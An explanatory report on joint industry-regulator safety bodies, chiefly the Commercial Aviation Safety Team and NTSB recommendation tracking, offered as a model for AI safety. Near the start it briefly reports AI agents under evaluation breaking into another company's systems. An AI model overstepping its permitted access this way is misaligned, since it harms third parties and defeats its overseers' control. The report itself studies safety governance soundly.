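# Joint industry-regulator bodies for issuing and tracking AI safety recommendations

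## What a joint safety body is and how its recommendations work

A joint safety body is a standing group in which firms and their regulator, often together with workers and operators, study accidents and less serious events, agree on safety recommendations, and later check whether anyone has carried them out. A well-known example is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which includes US airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

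A safety recommendation is a proposal that a named party take a specific action to reduce a stated hazard. It is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. A joint safety body therefore depends heavily on its members keeping their agreements, and it is fair to ask whether such agreements prevent any accidents.

The question became pressing for AI in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR reported in August. Other frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models) were building similar agents, as were deployers (organisations that use AI models in their own products or operations). If these companies don't learn from OpenAI's incident, their own agents may cause similar harm. AI had no long-established body to turn such a lesson into an agreed action with an owner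 and a deadline, though several proposals for one appeared during 2026. Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for an industry's activity, affects the chances of all of these proposals.

### Three alternatives

A regulator writes rules that firms must obey even when they disagree, and it can inspect firms, fine them and withdraw their licences. But rules take years to write, and the regulator usually knows less than the firms do about their daily operations.

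An independent investigator is a public body that investigates accidents and issues recommendations but neither regulates the industry nor operates in it. The standard example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and which Congress made independent in 1974. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) states that the agency has no authority to regulate or to start enforcement action. It is free to blame anyone, including the regulator. After a midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. A committee that included the Federal Aviation Administration might well have failed to agree on that finding.

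A self-regulatory body is run or funded by an industry and sets rules for its members, with or without a public supervisor. Its rules can be stricter than the law. It can also use peer evaluation, in which experts from other firms in the industry inspect a member's safety practice. Engineers may tell these visiting peers things they would keep from a government inspector. The weaknesses are that members pay for the organisation that judges them, and that firms outside it can ignore it.

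A joint safety body brings together the people who hold the data, the people who would have to make the change and the people who could compel it. The regulator can tell firms early whether a proposed fix is compatible with existing rules, and it can write a new rule if voluntary action stalls. An investigator or an industry club can only ask for a new rule. But a joint body's recommendations depend on agreement, so any member whose consent matters can weaken them, and a regulator that helped write a recommendation is badly placed to condemn it later. A joint body therefore works better alongside an independent investigator than in place of one.

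### The working cycle

Any body that works by issuing recommendations has six tasks, each of which can fail in a different way: collecting data, choosing a hazard, agreeing on a recommendation, assigning an owner and a date, tracking implementation, and measuring the effect.

Often the data does not exist. In October 2024, a streetcar in the Boston area passed a double-red signal and derailed. The NTSB reports that investigators could not determine why the operator had driven unsafely, because the vehicle had no image recorder. In other cases, firms withhold data for fear of lawsuits. Firms may also define incidents differently. Here, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. If one firm counts only harm and another also counts breaches of bounds, their figures cannot be added together.

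A joint body should choose which hazards to address by considering both how often each one arises and how bad the result would be. In practice, the latest disaster tends to draw attention away from hazards that kill more people in total, but only one or two at a time. Firms on the body also have a motive to pick hazards that someone else must pay to fix.

The NTSB aims for recommendations that are "actionable, effective, and measurable". Requiring consensus favors weaker wording, because every member will have to spend money to follow a recommendation to "install" something but can follow one to "consider installing" it for free.

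The owner of a recommendation needs the power to carry it out. After a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked the county's emergency management agency to update its plans. The agency did so, and the NTSB counts the recommendation as fully implemented. But Ohio law gives the agency no authority over fire and rescue services, so its new plan only recommends that any train cargo list the agency itself obtains go to the incident commander at once.

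Implementation tracking means recording who has carried out a recommendation, how far, by when, and with what effect on the hazard. This takes a lot of clerical work. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff analysed 132 responses, followed up 138 times by email or phone, and held 62 meetings with recipients and other interested parties. A committee of volunteers with other jobs will struggle to keep up that work, and will be tempted to accept members' accounts of their own progress without checking them.

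Measuring the effect is the step that bodies most easily skip. It requires a baseline collected at the start, before the change. It also requires waiting until the last operator has complied, and by then traffic and technology may have changed enough to explain any improvement.

### How the NTSB tracks a recommendation

The NTSB has kept records of its recommendations since 1967, so its system is a useful baseline for judging others. According to its *Safety Recommendations*, the board addresses each recommendation to the organisation best able to act, which may be a government agency, a manufacturer, an operator, a trade association or a labour union. By the NTSB's count, 56 of the 138 recommendations it issued in fiscal year 2025 went to the federal government, 39 to private companies, 24 to associations and three to labour unions.

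A recipient's duty to respond depends on who it is. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses, and the NTSB must publish it. That section of the law does not cover companies or unions, but the NTSB asks them to answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year after that. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states that the agency "can only make recommendations".

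DOT's July 2026 order, *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), replaced one from 1994. It requires each DOT agency to appoint a liaison officer, meet the NTSB at least quarterly, and report the status and next steps of every open recommendation to the department's policy office once a year. Agencies must also report serious disagreements upward, including impasses caused by the cost of regulating. A joint safety body could copy this rule on reporting disagreements at almost no expense.

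NTSB staff evaluate the replies and Board members approve a status for each recommendation. The main classes, condensed from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, are these:

| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | Automatically, from the day of issue |
| Open, response received | A reply has arrived but Board members have not yet approved an evaluation |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans an action, or an alternative, that would meet the aim |
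| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB still hopes to change its mind |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has completed the action or an adequate alternative |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient will not be moved, has missed the time goals or never replied |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the NTSB, had already complied or was the wrong addressee |
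| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced it |

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, uses a similar scheme, and its board also votes on each status. Progressive Railroading has reported that NTSB policy allows three to five years to complete a recommended action. After that, the NTSB should close the recommendation as unacceptable unless it sees progress or thinks the issue is important enough to keep open.

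The NTSB's response to a seaplane crash shows how the system works. In September 2022 a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter fell into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, a part came unscrewed in flight, and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer. The company revised its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace the lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism, clarified the assembly instructions, and notified every operator about unapproved seals that could make correct assembly harder. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026, about three and a half years after the crash.

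By 30 September 2025 the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations and closed 82 percent of them in an acceptable status, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Another 1,143, about 7 percent, were still open. The 82 percent rate is high for a body that cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

That figure is also an average over nearly six decades and more than 2,500 recipients, and the record with regulators looks much worse. By the NTSB's count, 197 recommendations to DOT agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response at the end of 2025, 60 of them at the FAA. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or had replaced them after a later crash. A journalism centre counted action on just five of 81 recommendations to the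 Federal Railroad Administration, as Trains.com reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Progress can be slow even after a famous accident. In July 2026, six months after issuing 50 recommendations on the Reagan National collision, the NTSB credited Congress with significant steps but complained that many serious safety gaps were no closer to a remedy.

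### Why "accepted" is not "effective"

The NTSB classifies a recommendation as closed and acceptable when the recipient's response indicates that the action is complete. The definition does not mention accidents. In the seaplane case, the action was a revised manual and a notice. The status does not measure how many mechanics follow the manual or how many aircraft still fly with the wrong seals.

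The gap grows when a recommendation only asks its recipient to encourage others to act. After a ship's anchor struck an underwater oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB recommended that the federal pipeline regulator issue a bulletin promoting safety management systems, which are company-wide routines for finding and correcting hazards. The regulator issued the bulletin in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the case among its adopted recommendations. That entry would be the same if every pipeline company in the country had ignored the bulletin. An investigator or a joint body could therefore raise its acceptance rate towards 100 percent by asking for more bulletins.

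The NTSB has acknowledged this limit. It does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, according to its *status definitions*, an archived page from 2008. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress in the 2025 annual report that the agency's full impact is hard to quantify because success means that something does not happen. Crashes from a missing lock ring, for example, are so rare that counting them could not prove whether a new manual works. But the difficulty of measuring the recommendations' effect is not evidence that they have one.

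### Tests of evidence

Showing that a safety body reduced harm requires an estimate of how many accidents would have happened without it. If an industry's accident rate was already falling by 5 percent a year, ten more years of that trend would reduce it by 40 percent even without the body. A better test is to compare a type of accident the body concentrated on with one it left alone. If the body was effective, the first type should fall faster. If both fall together, new equipment or lighter traffic may be the cause.

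Comparing members' accident rates with those of non-members is misleading because careful firms tend to join safety programmes. If a body's members have half the accident rate of other firms, they may have had half the rate before they joined. It is more useful to compare the change in members' rates with the change among similar firms outside the body, but this is impossible where every firm belongs.

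Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 100 operators are equally safe and each averages two accidents a year, about five of them will have five or more accidents in any given year by chance. Those operators will average between five and six accidents that year and about two the next. If a safety programme enrolled them after the bad year, their accidents would fall by more than 60 percent on average even if the programme had no effect. Governments and industries often set up safety bodies just after a run of disasters, so simple before-and-after figures will tend to make those bodies look more effective than they are.

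The last test is whether the evidence measures harms, such as deaths, injuries and damage per flight or operating hour, or only actions, such as meetings held, recommendations closed and members enrolled. Counts of actions can show that a recommendation had no effect, because one that nobody carried out cannot have prevented anything, but they cannot show that a recommendation reduced harm.

### Near misses and non-punitive reporting

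Harm counts are also hard to interpret when harms are rare. An industry that averages one catastrophe a year has about a one in twenty chance of going three years without one by luck alone. A body that waits for accidents learns slowly, and people die in the accidents it learns from.

For this reason safety bodies collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close or a track worker just stepping clear of a train. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, and the people involved have survived and can explain what happened. But near misses are an imperfect substitute for accidents, because the events that nearly cause small accidents may have little in common with the causes of the largest ones.

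Many near misses leave no trace unless someone reports them. Non-punitive reporting is a promise not to punish a person or firm for an error they report in good faith. The promise applies within stated limits and usually does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. A mechanic who admits a mistake risks both his job and his licence, so a promise from only his employer or only the regulator gives him little protection. A joint safety body includes both employers and the regulator, so they can make the promise together.

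The promise is harder to defend for companies than for individuals, because a company may save a lot of money by cutting corners, while a mechanic gains little. A company that can avoid every penalty by reporting has less reason to spend on prevention.

Figures from reporting schemes are also easy to misread. If near-miss reports double in a year, the work may have become more dangerous, or workers may have started to trust the scheme. A body that treats every rise as a failure will discourage its members from reporting.

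## The Commercial Aviation Safety Team: from accident data to tracked recommendations

By the mid-1990s the airline accident rate had stopped falling. For ten years the world's airlines had wrecked about 1.4 aircraft per million flights. Boeing expected the number of large jets in service to grow from about 12,600 in 1997 to more than 25,000 by 2016, which at a constant accident rate would mean nearly one wrecked airliner a week. William Bozin, in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, gives this forecast as a reason why US airlines and manufacturers began the work that led to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Bozin wrote as an industry insider, having been senior director of safety at the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body.

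### Two commissions and an industry group

The White House convened a commission on aviation safety and security after a Boeing 747 crashed off Long Island in 1996. In February 1997 the commission called on government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. A second commission, which Congress had asked to advise the FAA, reported that December. According to SKYbrary's online article *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, the second commission recommended that the FAA and the industry write a single plan to carry out many existing safety recommendations, with milestones to measure progress. US aviation already had plenty of recommendations but needed an agreed order of priority and a way to check that they were being followed.

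The industry had started work before either commission reported. In January 1997 the Air Transport Association, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, founded the Industry Safety Strategy Team. They left the government out at first, although Bozin writes that they knew they would need it. The team published a safety agenda that December. Bozin concedes that its remedies were broad and came from an initial review of accidents, without the rigorous analysis that came later.

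The FAA announced its own agenda, Safer Skies, in April 1998. It covered almost the same topics as the industry's agenda because industry and government had been discussing a merger since early that year. In mid-1998 they created a single body in which both were equal partners, instead of two separate groups that cooperated. CAST adopted a charter that fall and elected two chairs, one from industry and one from government.

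Sources disagree about when CAST began. The FAA gives 1997, while the speaker's notes to a presentation by CAST (2016) give early 1998. The choice of date affects any comparison of accident rates before and after CAST, since one bad year can change the baseline a great deal.

CAST adopted the White House commission's target and promised to cut the fatal accident rate of US airlines by 80 percent by 2007. It later set a second target of halving the remaining fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. Because each target had a number and a date, the public could see if CAST missed it, which would not have been possible with a general promise to improve safety.

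### Who sits on CAST

A membership chart from CAST (2016) lists five government members: the FAA, NASA, the Department of Defense, and the aviation regulators of the European Union and Canada. The industry side includes Boeing, Airbus, General Electric (which also represents two other engine makers), several trade associations, pilots' unions and the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. The NTSB attends only as an observer, which leaves it free to criticise CAST's decisions later.

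The same chart shows the air traffic controllers' union as an observer, although SKYbrary lists it as a full member. Neither source includes a mechanics' union or a passengers' group. Pilots therefore have a say in any enhancement that would change their work, while mechanics must rely on their employers to represent them.

The FAA counted 70 scheduled US airlines in 2018. A handful of trade associations represent them on CAST, and no airline has a seat in its own name. This keeps the group small enough for a discussion, but an association cannot install equipment or retrain a pilot, so after CAST agrees on a measure, the associations still have to persuade their members to adopt it.

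### Consensus and voluntary action

CAST's members decide by consensus, and its recommendations, called safety enhancements, are voluntary. *Guidance Material for New Collaborative Safety Team (CST) Implementation*, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, explains how such a team should work for countries that want to copy CAST. According to the guide, members take part as equals, and the team's purpose is to produce enhancements that companies can adopt voluntarily rather than new regulations.

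The guide also explains how to get organisations to keep to a voluntary agreement. Members of the steering committee should be senior enough to influence decisions in their own companies. Each organisation that charters a study should have a representative on the team that carries it out, so that the organisation accepts the result. The guide says these representatives should set aside their employers' objectives, but also that they need their supervisors' full support. An engineer may find it hard to set aside her company's objectives and keep her supervisor's support if her team is about to recommend something that would cost the company $50 million.

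CAST's recommendations are voluntary, so an airline may reject a remedy, but it must consider the risk that the remedy addresses. Since 2018 the FAA has required every scheduled airline to run a safety management system, which must identify hazards and assess their risks. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they may increase their surveillance of an airline that has not. A purely private safety group would have no inspectors to make these checks.

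### The working groups

CAST itself approves plans and leaves most of the work to smaller groups, whose names look alike.

| Group | Work |
|---|---|
| Joint Safety Analysis Team (JSAT) | Finds out why one type of accident happens and proposes ways to prevent it |
| Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT) | Decides which proposals are feasible and writes plans for carrying them out |
| Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT) | Does both jobs, in place of two separate teams |
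| Joint Implementation Measurement Data Analysis Team (JIMDAT) | Keeps the master plan, measures the effect of enhancements and looks for the next hazard to study |

An analysis team begins with a set of accidents of one type. Its members read the investigators' report on each accident, and each writes a separate account of the sequence of events. The team then combines these accounts into a master sequence. Writing separately first makes it harder for one confident expert to determine the team's account before the others have formed their own.

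For each important event in the sequence, the team writes a problem statement describing what went wrong and why, for example, "The crew descended too early because they misread the approach chart." The team adds any contributing factors, such as fatigue or bad weather, and then proposes interventions. ICAO's guide recommends describing an intervention as a general requirement instead of specifying particular hardware, and looking for interventions that solve more than one problem. General requirements also help commercially, because Boeing and Airbus can both accept a requirement that neither company's suppliers have patented.

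An implementation team then assesses whether each intervention is feasible, writes the plan, and sends it to CAST for approval. According to Bozin, the same team then monitors the work with the organisations responsible for it, using performance measures and milestones. The team therefore learns whether its judgement of what was realistic was correct.

Most proposed interventions do not become separate safety enhancements. Slides that CAST presented in 2008 report teams of 45 to 50 specialists, more than 450 problem statements and more than 900 proposed interventions. The plan then contained 70 safety enhancements. CAST had completed 47 of them, including changes to crew training, maintenance procedures and operating procedures. The 23 still under way covered topics including aircraft design and icing. By March 2016 the plan had grown to 96 enhancements, of which 68 were complete.

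The early plan favoured changes that airlines could make to aircraft they already owned. Bozin points out that a large share of the airliners that would fly in 2007 already existed in 1998, and that manufacturers had already designed most of the others. Safer designs for new aircraft could therefore do little to help CAST meet its first deadline.

### Choosing what to study and what to do

Each study occupies dozens of experts, so CAST needs a rule for choosing which hazards to study. It uses a chart that combines the severity of a type of accident with the number of years before at least one is likely at the current rate. CAST's guideline is one accident in 20 years. Greater risks qualify for a study, and JIMDAT monitors the lesser ones.

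CAST accounts for severity by measuring fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who die. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, and a crash that kills half counts as a half. A crash that kills all 19 people on a commuter aircraft therefore counts as much as one that kills all 300 on a large jet.

To estimate what an enhancement would achieve, a team needs three figures: the share of total risk that the hazard accounts for, the share of those accidents that the enhancement would prevent where it is in use, and the share of flights that will use it. Suppose that one type of crash accounts for 20 percent of the risk, that a new device would prevent 70 percent of such crashes, and that aircraft with the device make 90 percent of flights. The expected reduction in total risk is:

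0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.126, or 12.6 percent.

The first of these figures is close to a real one. In controlled flight into terrain, a crew unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually at night or in cloud. According to CAST's slides, such crashes caused 312 of the 1,585 deaths in accidents involving US operators between 1987 and 1996, or just under 20 percent. Worldwide the share was 32 percent, and using it instead would raise the answer from 12.6 to about 20 percent. CAST's analysts studied accidents from around the world because the US had too few, so they had to be careful not to assume that US risks followed the same pattern. In the US, loss of control in flight killed more people than controlled flight into terrain.

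The 70 percent is less certain, since nobody can observe how well a device will work before airlines use it. If the true figure is 50 percent, the reduction falls to 9 percent. The 90 percent can also be misleading. If the other 10 percent are the flights to mountain airports, the flights that would benefit most from the device don't have it.

The risk reductions from several enhancements cannot simply be added together if they prevent some of the same crashes. A hypothetical training course that would prevent half of the same crashes as the device, and that reaches 80 percent of crews, would reduce total risk by 8 percent on its own. Adding that to the device's 12.6 percent gives 20.6 percent, which is more than the whole risk from this type of crash. The course can only prevent crashes that the device has not already prevented, which account for 7.4 percent of total risk. It would remove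 40 percent of that, or about 3 percentage points, so the two together would reduce total risk by about 15.6 percent. Even this assumes that the course works equally well on the crashes that the device misses. Such overlap is one reason CAST's analysts had to examine interventions for synergy as well as effectiveness, as its slides mention they did.

CAST then compared the benefit with the cost. A chart in its 2016 overview shows costs on a scale that runs to $10 billion, along with the share of risk that the enhancements would eliminate by 2007 and by 2020, and it marks the approved plan. Comparing packages this way shows which ones add a lot of cost for little extra safety. Suppose one package removes 60 percent of the risk for $1 billion and another removes 63 percent for $5 billion. The extra three percentage points would cost $4 billion. Any such comparison can be skewed, because firms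 know their own costs best and have a reason to exaggerate the cost of changes they would rather avoid.

The same overview estimates that the plan would save the industry about $71 per flight in accident costs, or $852 million a year. But the estimate compares the historical cost of accidents with a forecast for 2020, so it assumes that the enhancements will work as CAST expected. In 2008 CAST had also projected that its plan would reduce fatality risk by 74 percent by 2020. Both projections were useful for choosing a plan, but neither is evidence that the plan worked. The FAA's better-known claim, that fatality risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, describes past results rather than a forecast.

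### One enhancement from start to finish: terrain warnings

CAST began by studying accidents in which aircraft flew into terrain. These were the deadliest type of airline accident in the world, killing 2,396 people between 1987 and 1996. US airliners already had to carry a ground proximity warning system, which senses the ground directly below and so gives little warning of a steep mountain ahead. Newer equipment, which the FAA calls a terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can alert the crew much earlier.

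The first analysis team completed its report in late 1998 and passed it to the first implementation team. The industry's agenda of December 1997 had already listed enhanced ground proximity warnings as a way to prevent these crashes, along with better training and more accurate navigation. The formal analysis gave CAST stronger grounds for a remedy its members had largely chosen already.

At first, airlines could choose whether to buy and install the new terrain warning system. In March 2000 the FAA adopted a rule, section 121.354 of the federal aviation regulations, that required it on turbine-powered airliners built after 29 March 2002. Airlines had until 29 March 2005 to fit it to older ones. The rule made airlines responsible for equipping each aircraft and set deadlines that inspectors could enforce. By 2008 CAST listed terrain warning systems among its completed enhancements.

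One of CAST's best-known enhancements became compulsory within two years of the first analysis, which complicates CAST's reputation as a success of voluntary action. Consensus may still have helped, because airlines that helped choose a remedy have less reason to fight a rule requiring it. But this case doesn't show how many airlines would have bought the equipment if the FAA had left the decision to them.

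The FAA reports that, after CAST had marked the enhancement complete, voluntary safety data showed that the system sometimes gave warnings that pilots considered wrong or too cautious. Pilots who hear many false alarms may start to ignore real ones too. Analysts identified the conditions that set off alerts when an aircraft was in no danger, and CAST adopted two further enhancements to reduce these alerts. Reports of nuisance alerts then fell.

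The FAA gives no figure for that decline, and a drop in voluntary reports can also mean that pilots have stopped reporting. Still, CAST did more than the NTSB's tracking requires. It later checked how the equipment was performing, found that it had created a new hazard, and acted before the hazard caused any known crash.

### Where the data comes from

CAST began by using accident reports to help reduce accidents. By 2016, US airline accidents were few and no longer had common causes, according to the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016). The team therefore had to learn from flights that ended safely, using several kinds of data.

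The oldest is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential reports of errors and hazards, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA pays for the system but does not collect the reports, because people would be less willing to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. FAA rules forbid using these reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

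The second source is employee reporting at individual airlines, which the FAA began to introduce in the late 1990s. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, an employee sends a report to a committee that usually includes the airline, the union and the FAA. The members review it together and try to agree on what to do, so each committee is a small joint safety body. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

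The FAA gives an example from 2017, when an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the mistake and explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. A flight recorder would have shown investigators where the aircraft landed, but not what the pilots saw. Because the crew spoke freely, the airport could fix the lights before another crew made the same mistake.

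Airlines collect the third kind of data from flight recorders. In a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, they analyse recordings from routine flights to find events such as unstable approaches, when an aircraft comes in too fast or too high. Airlines can find errors this way that the crew never noticed or chose not to report. They can also calculate how often an event happens, for example that 3 percent of their approaches to a certain runway are unstable. Written reports cannot provide this rate, because ten reports might represent ten events or a thousand. Airlines still need the written reports because the recordings contain little information about why an event happened.

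Each airline has data only on its own flights, so a hazard that occurs once a year at each of 40 airlines may look like an isolated event to each of them. CAST created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) to pool the data. According to CAST's slides, analysts had been unable to search recorder data and written reports together, and refining a single query could take days. The industry also lacked common definitions.

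ASIAS grew quickly, connecting about 185 data sources in 2016 and including 46 of the country's 70 scheduled airlines by 2018. Participating operators accounted for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations. Market concentration helped, since persuading a few dozen airlines was enough to cover nearly all flights. This coverage does less to protect passengers on the smallest carriers, whose problems may differ from those of large ones.

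CAST began using pooled ASIAS data to develop safety enhancements and to check whether earlier ones were working. The FAA reported in 2018 that CAST had adopted more than 100 enhancements since its start and that the latest 22 drew on ASIAS data. Safety staff from airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA also meet twice a year at InfoShare, a closed event where they describe problems that may not yet show up in any database. By 2018, more than 800 people were taking part. JIMDAT assesses many of the issues they raise.

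### The move to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team

In June 2024 the government and the industry placed CAST inside a new, larger body. The FAA's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2025) calls this body the Aviation Safety Team, but it now uses the name U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST). USAST brings together CAST, ASIAS, and the teams for private flying, helicopters and drones. An industry executive and an FAA executive lead it.

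CAST itself prepared the change. According to USAST, it gathered nearly 100 experts, who recommended better governance of ASIAS and CAST and a common framework for the separate safety teams. Risks increasingly involve more than one part of aviation. For instance, a team that represents airlines covers only one side of a possible collision between an airliner and a helicopter. The experts also wanted to identify hazards sooner and use machine learning more.

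The old process could be slow. In March 2016 CAST said that within a few months it would finish analyzing takeoffs with wrongly set controls, such as flaps in the wrong position. SKYbrary's *CAST Reports* lists the public version of the team's report with a date of June 2018. Airlines then had to put the recommendations into practice. A two-year delay is easier to tolerate in aviation, where aircraft stay in service for decades, than in an industry whose products change every few months.

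Under the new structure, a company or another participant submits a possible hazard to a central registry, whose staff gather data and prepare a preliminary analysis. USAST then decides how urgent the issue is and can assign it to one of the older teams. Those teams still write voluntary enhancements, according to USAST's FAQ, but USAST now directs and coordinates their work through the registry. The registry also tracks each issue through to the measures airlines take and the results.

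USAST's criteria for taking up an issue are looser than CAST's guideline of one accident in 20 years. The hazard must affect several parts of aviation, or several organisations within one part. It must also meet one of four conditions: existing procedures seem inadequate, the risk seems high but nobody has assessed it across the whole system, a coming change may weaken existing protections, or the issue is, or could become, highly visible.

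The first three conditions let USAST act on a new hazard before there are enough accidents to calculate a rate. The fourth is more worrying, since a frightening video of a minor hazard could draw experts away from less dramatic problems that kill more people. But a body that ignored public alarm might soon lose the political support it needs to work on anything else.

### Who may see what

Airlines share data on the condition that nobody uses it against them. ASIAS gives its users combined results without the names of airlines or crews. ICAO's guide offers as a model a confidentiality agreement from a regional team in the Americas. Under that agreement, participants may not use each other's information for commercial, competitive, punitive or legal purposes, record the meetings, or discuss them on social media.

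These promises would offer little protection if a journalist or lawyer could obtain the same information from the FAA. The Freedom of Information Act normally gives the public access to government records, but a separate law allows the FAA to withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily if it first issues an order explaining why. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed to protect what participants submit to USAST and its registry, with no time limit. The FAA has since made the order final, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*.

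The protection does not cover possible crimes, substance abuse, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or intentional violations. The proposed order also excluded information that generally shows "a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That phrase could describe a large share of ordinary human error, so the protection depends partly on how narrowly the FAA reads it. The FAA may also publish combined figures without names, for instance to explain why it wants to change a rule.

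Besides reports of hazards, the order covers information on whether a particular company has adopted an enhancement, how fully, by what method and with what results. The FAA argues that companies have wide discretion over whether to adopt enhancements, and that they would stop reporting their progress if outsiders could use the information for other purposes. This is plausible, because an airline that had declined a recommendation and then suffered a crash would expect its refusal to be quoted in court.

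A serious drawback is that passengers cannot find out which airlines have adopted a CAST enhancement, whereas anyone can look up how a company responded to an NTSB recommendation. Independent researchers also cannot compare the later safety records of airlines that adopted the enhancement with those that did not, which would be one of the best available tests of whether it worked. CAST and the FAA could make that comparison, but both have an interest in a favourable answer.

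## Whether the aviation team made flying safer, and what it missed

The best-known evidence for CAST is the FAA's figure that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. This figure can't be compared directly with the target CAST had adopted, an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate by 2007, because fatality risk and the fatal accident rate are different measures.

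### What the 83 percent measures

A fatal accident rate is the number of accidents in which anyone dies, divided by the number of flights, so a crash that kills one passenger counts as much as one that kills 200. CAST's fatality risk measure instead weights each accident by the share of people on board who die.

Fatality risk can fall sharply while the fatal accident rate stays the same. As a simplified example, suppose airlines have ten fatal accidents in each of two decades, over the same number of flights. Everyone on board dies in the first decade's accidents, but only 17 percent of those on board die in each of the second decade's. Fatality risk has fallen by 83 percent, and the fatal accident rate has not changed. An 83 percent fall in fatality risk therefore does not show that CAST met a target for the fatal accident rate, though fatality risk may well be the better measure of what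 passengers care about.

The baseline is also unclear. In its public statements of 2016 and 2018, the FAA gives no starting value, final value or formula. No passenger died in a crash of a scheduled US airliner in 1998 or 2008, so the FAA cannot have simply compared those two years. The starting figure, at least, must be an average over several years or an estimate from a model. A baseline that included 1996, when a Boeing 747 crashed off Long Island, would make the later years look better than one that began in 1997. The FAA also doesn't say whether it counted the four airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001.

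The end date also favors CAST, because it excludes the February 2009 crash of a commuter airliner near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people. CAST's second goal covers 2010 to 2025, so it excludes the crash too.

The FAA helps lead CAST, so it is reporting on its own project, and it has been inconsistent about how much credit CAST deserves. In one part of its 2016 leaflet, the FAA attributes the 83 percent to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". In another part, it credits only CAST's cooperative approach. That passage explains the agency's new policy of relying less on punishment, for which CAST was a useful example.

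### Other reasons for the fall

The FAA says CAST and these other changes have virtually eliminated the traditional common causes of airline accidents: controlled flight into terrain, weather, wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) and crews' failure to complete checklists. This is more informative than the overall figure because readers can compare the accidents CAST worked on with those it did not.

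But even that comparison could not separate CAST's effect from that of the FAA's rule requiring terrain warning systems, which took effect in the middle of the ten-year period. If crashes into terrain fell faster than other types, the cause could be CAST's analysis, the rule, or the manufacturers who had developed the equipment before CAST existed. CAST's share depends on how long the FAA and the airlines would have taken to bring the equipment into use without it. If CAST sped this up by two years, it deserves credit only for the crashes prevented in those two years.

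Newer aircraft are another explanation. Manufacturers had designed most of them before CAST began, and airlines would have bought some of them anyway.

Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that the risk of death per passenger boarding worldwide has halved about once a decade since the late 1960s. If US airlines had followed that trend, their risk would have fallen by 50 percent in ten years. The remaining risk would have had to fall by another 66 percent to reach an 83 percent reduction. The comparison is imperfect, since the worldwide figure includes US flights and foreign airlines bought much of the same equipment. But it suggests that a large part of the 83 percent reduction would have happened without CAST.

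CAST expected its plan to take until 2020 to reduce fatality risk by 74 percent, but the FAA reports that risk had already fallen by 83 percent by 2008. Unless the two figures use different baselines, either CAST underestimated its plan's effect or something else, possibly luck, also contributed to the decline.

The timing suggests that CAST helped, since the accident rate had stopped falling before airlines and regulators began to cooperate, and the improvement in the US came afterwards. Experienced officials also believe the cooperation mattered. In November 2026 Warren Randolph, the acting head of aviation safety at the NTSB, called the decision to come together a key lesson of the 1990s accidents, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). His opinion deserves some weight because the NTSB often criticises the FAA, but he did not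 estimate what would have happened without the cooperation.

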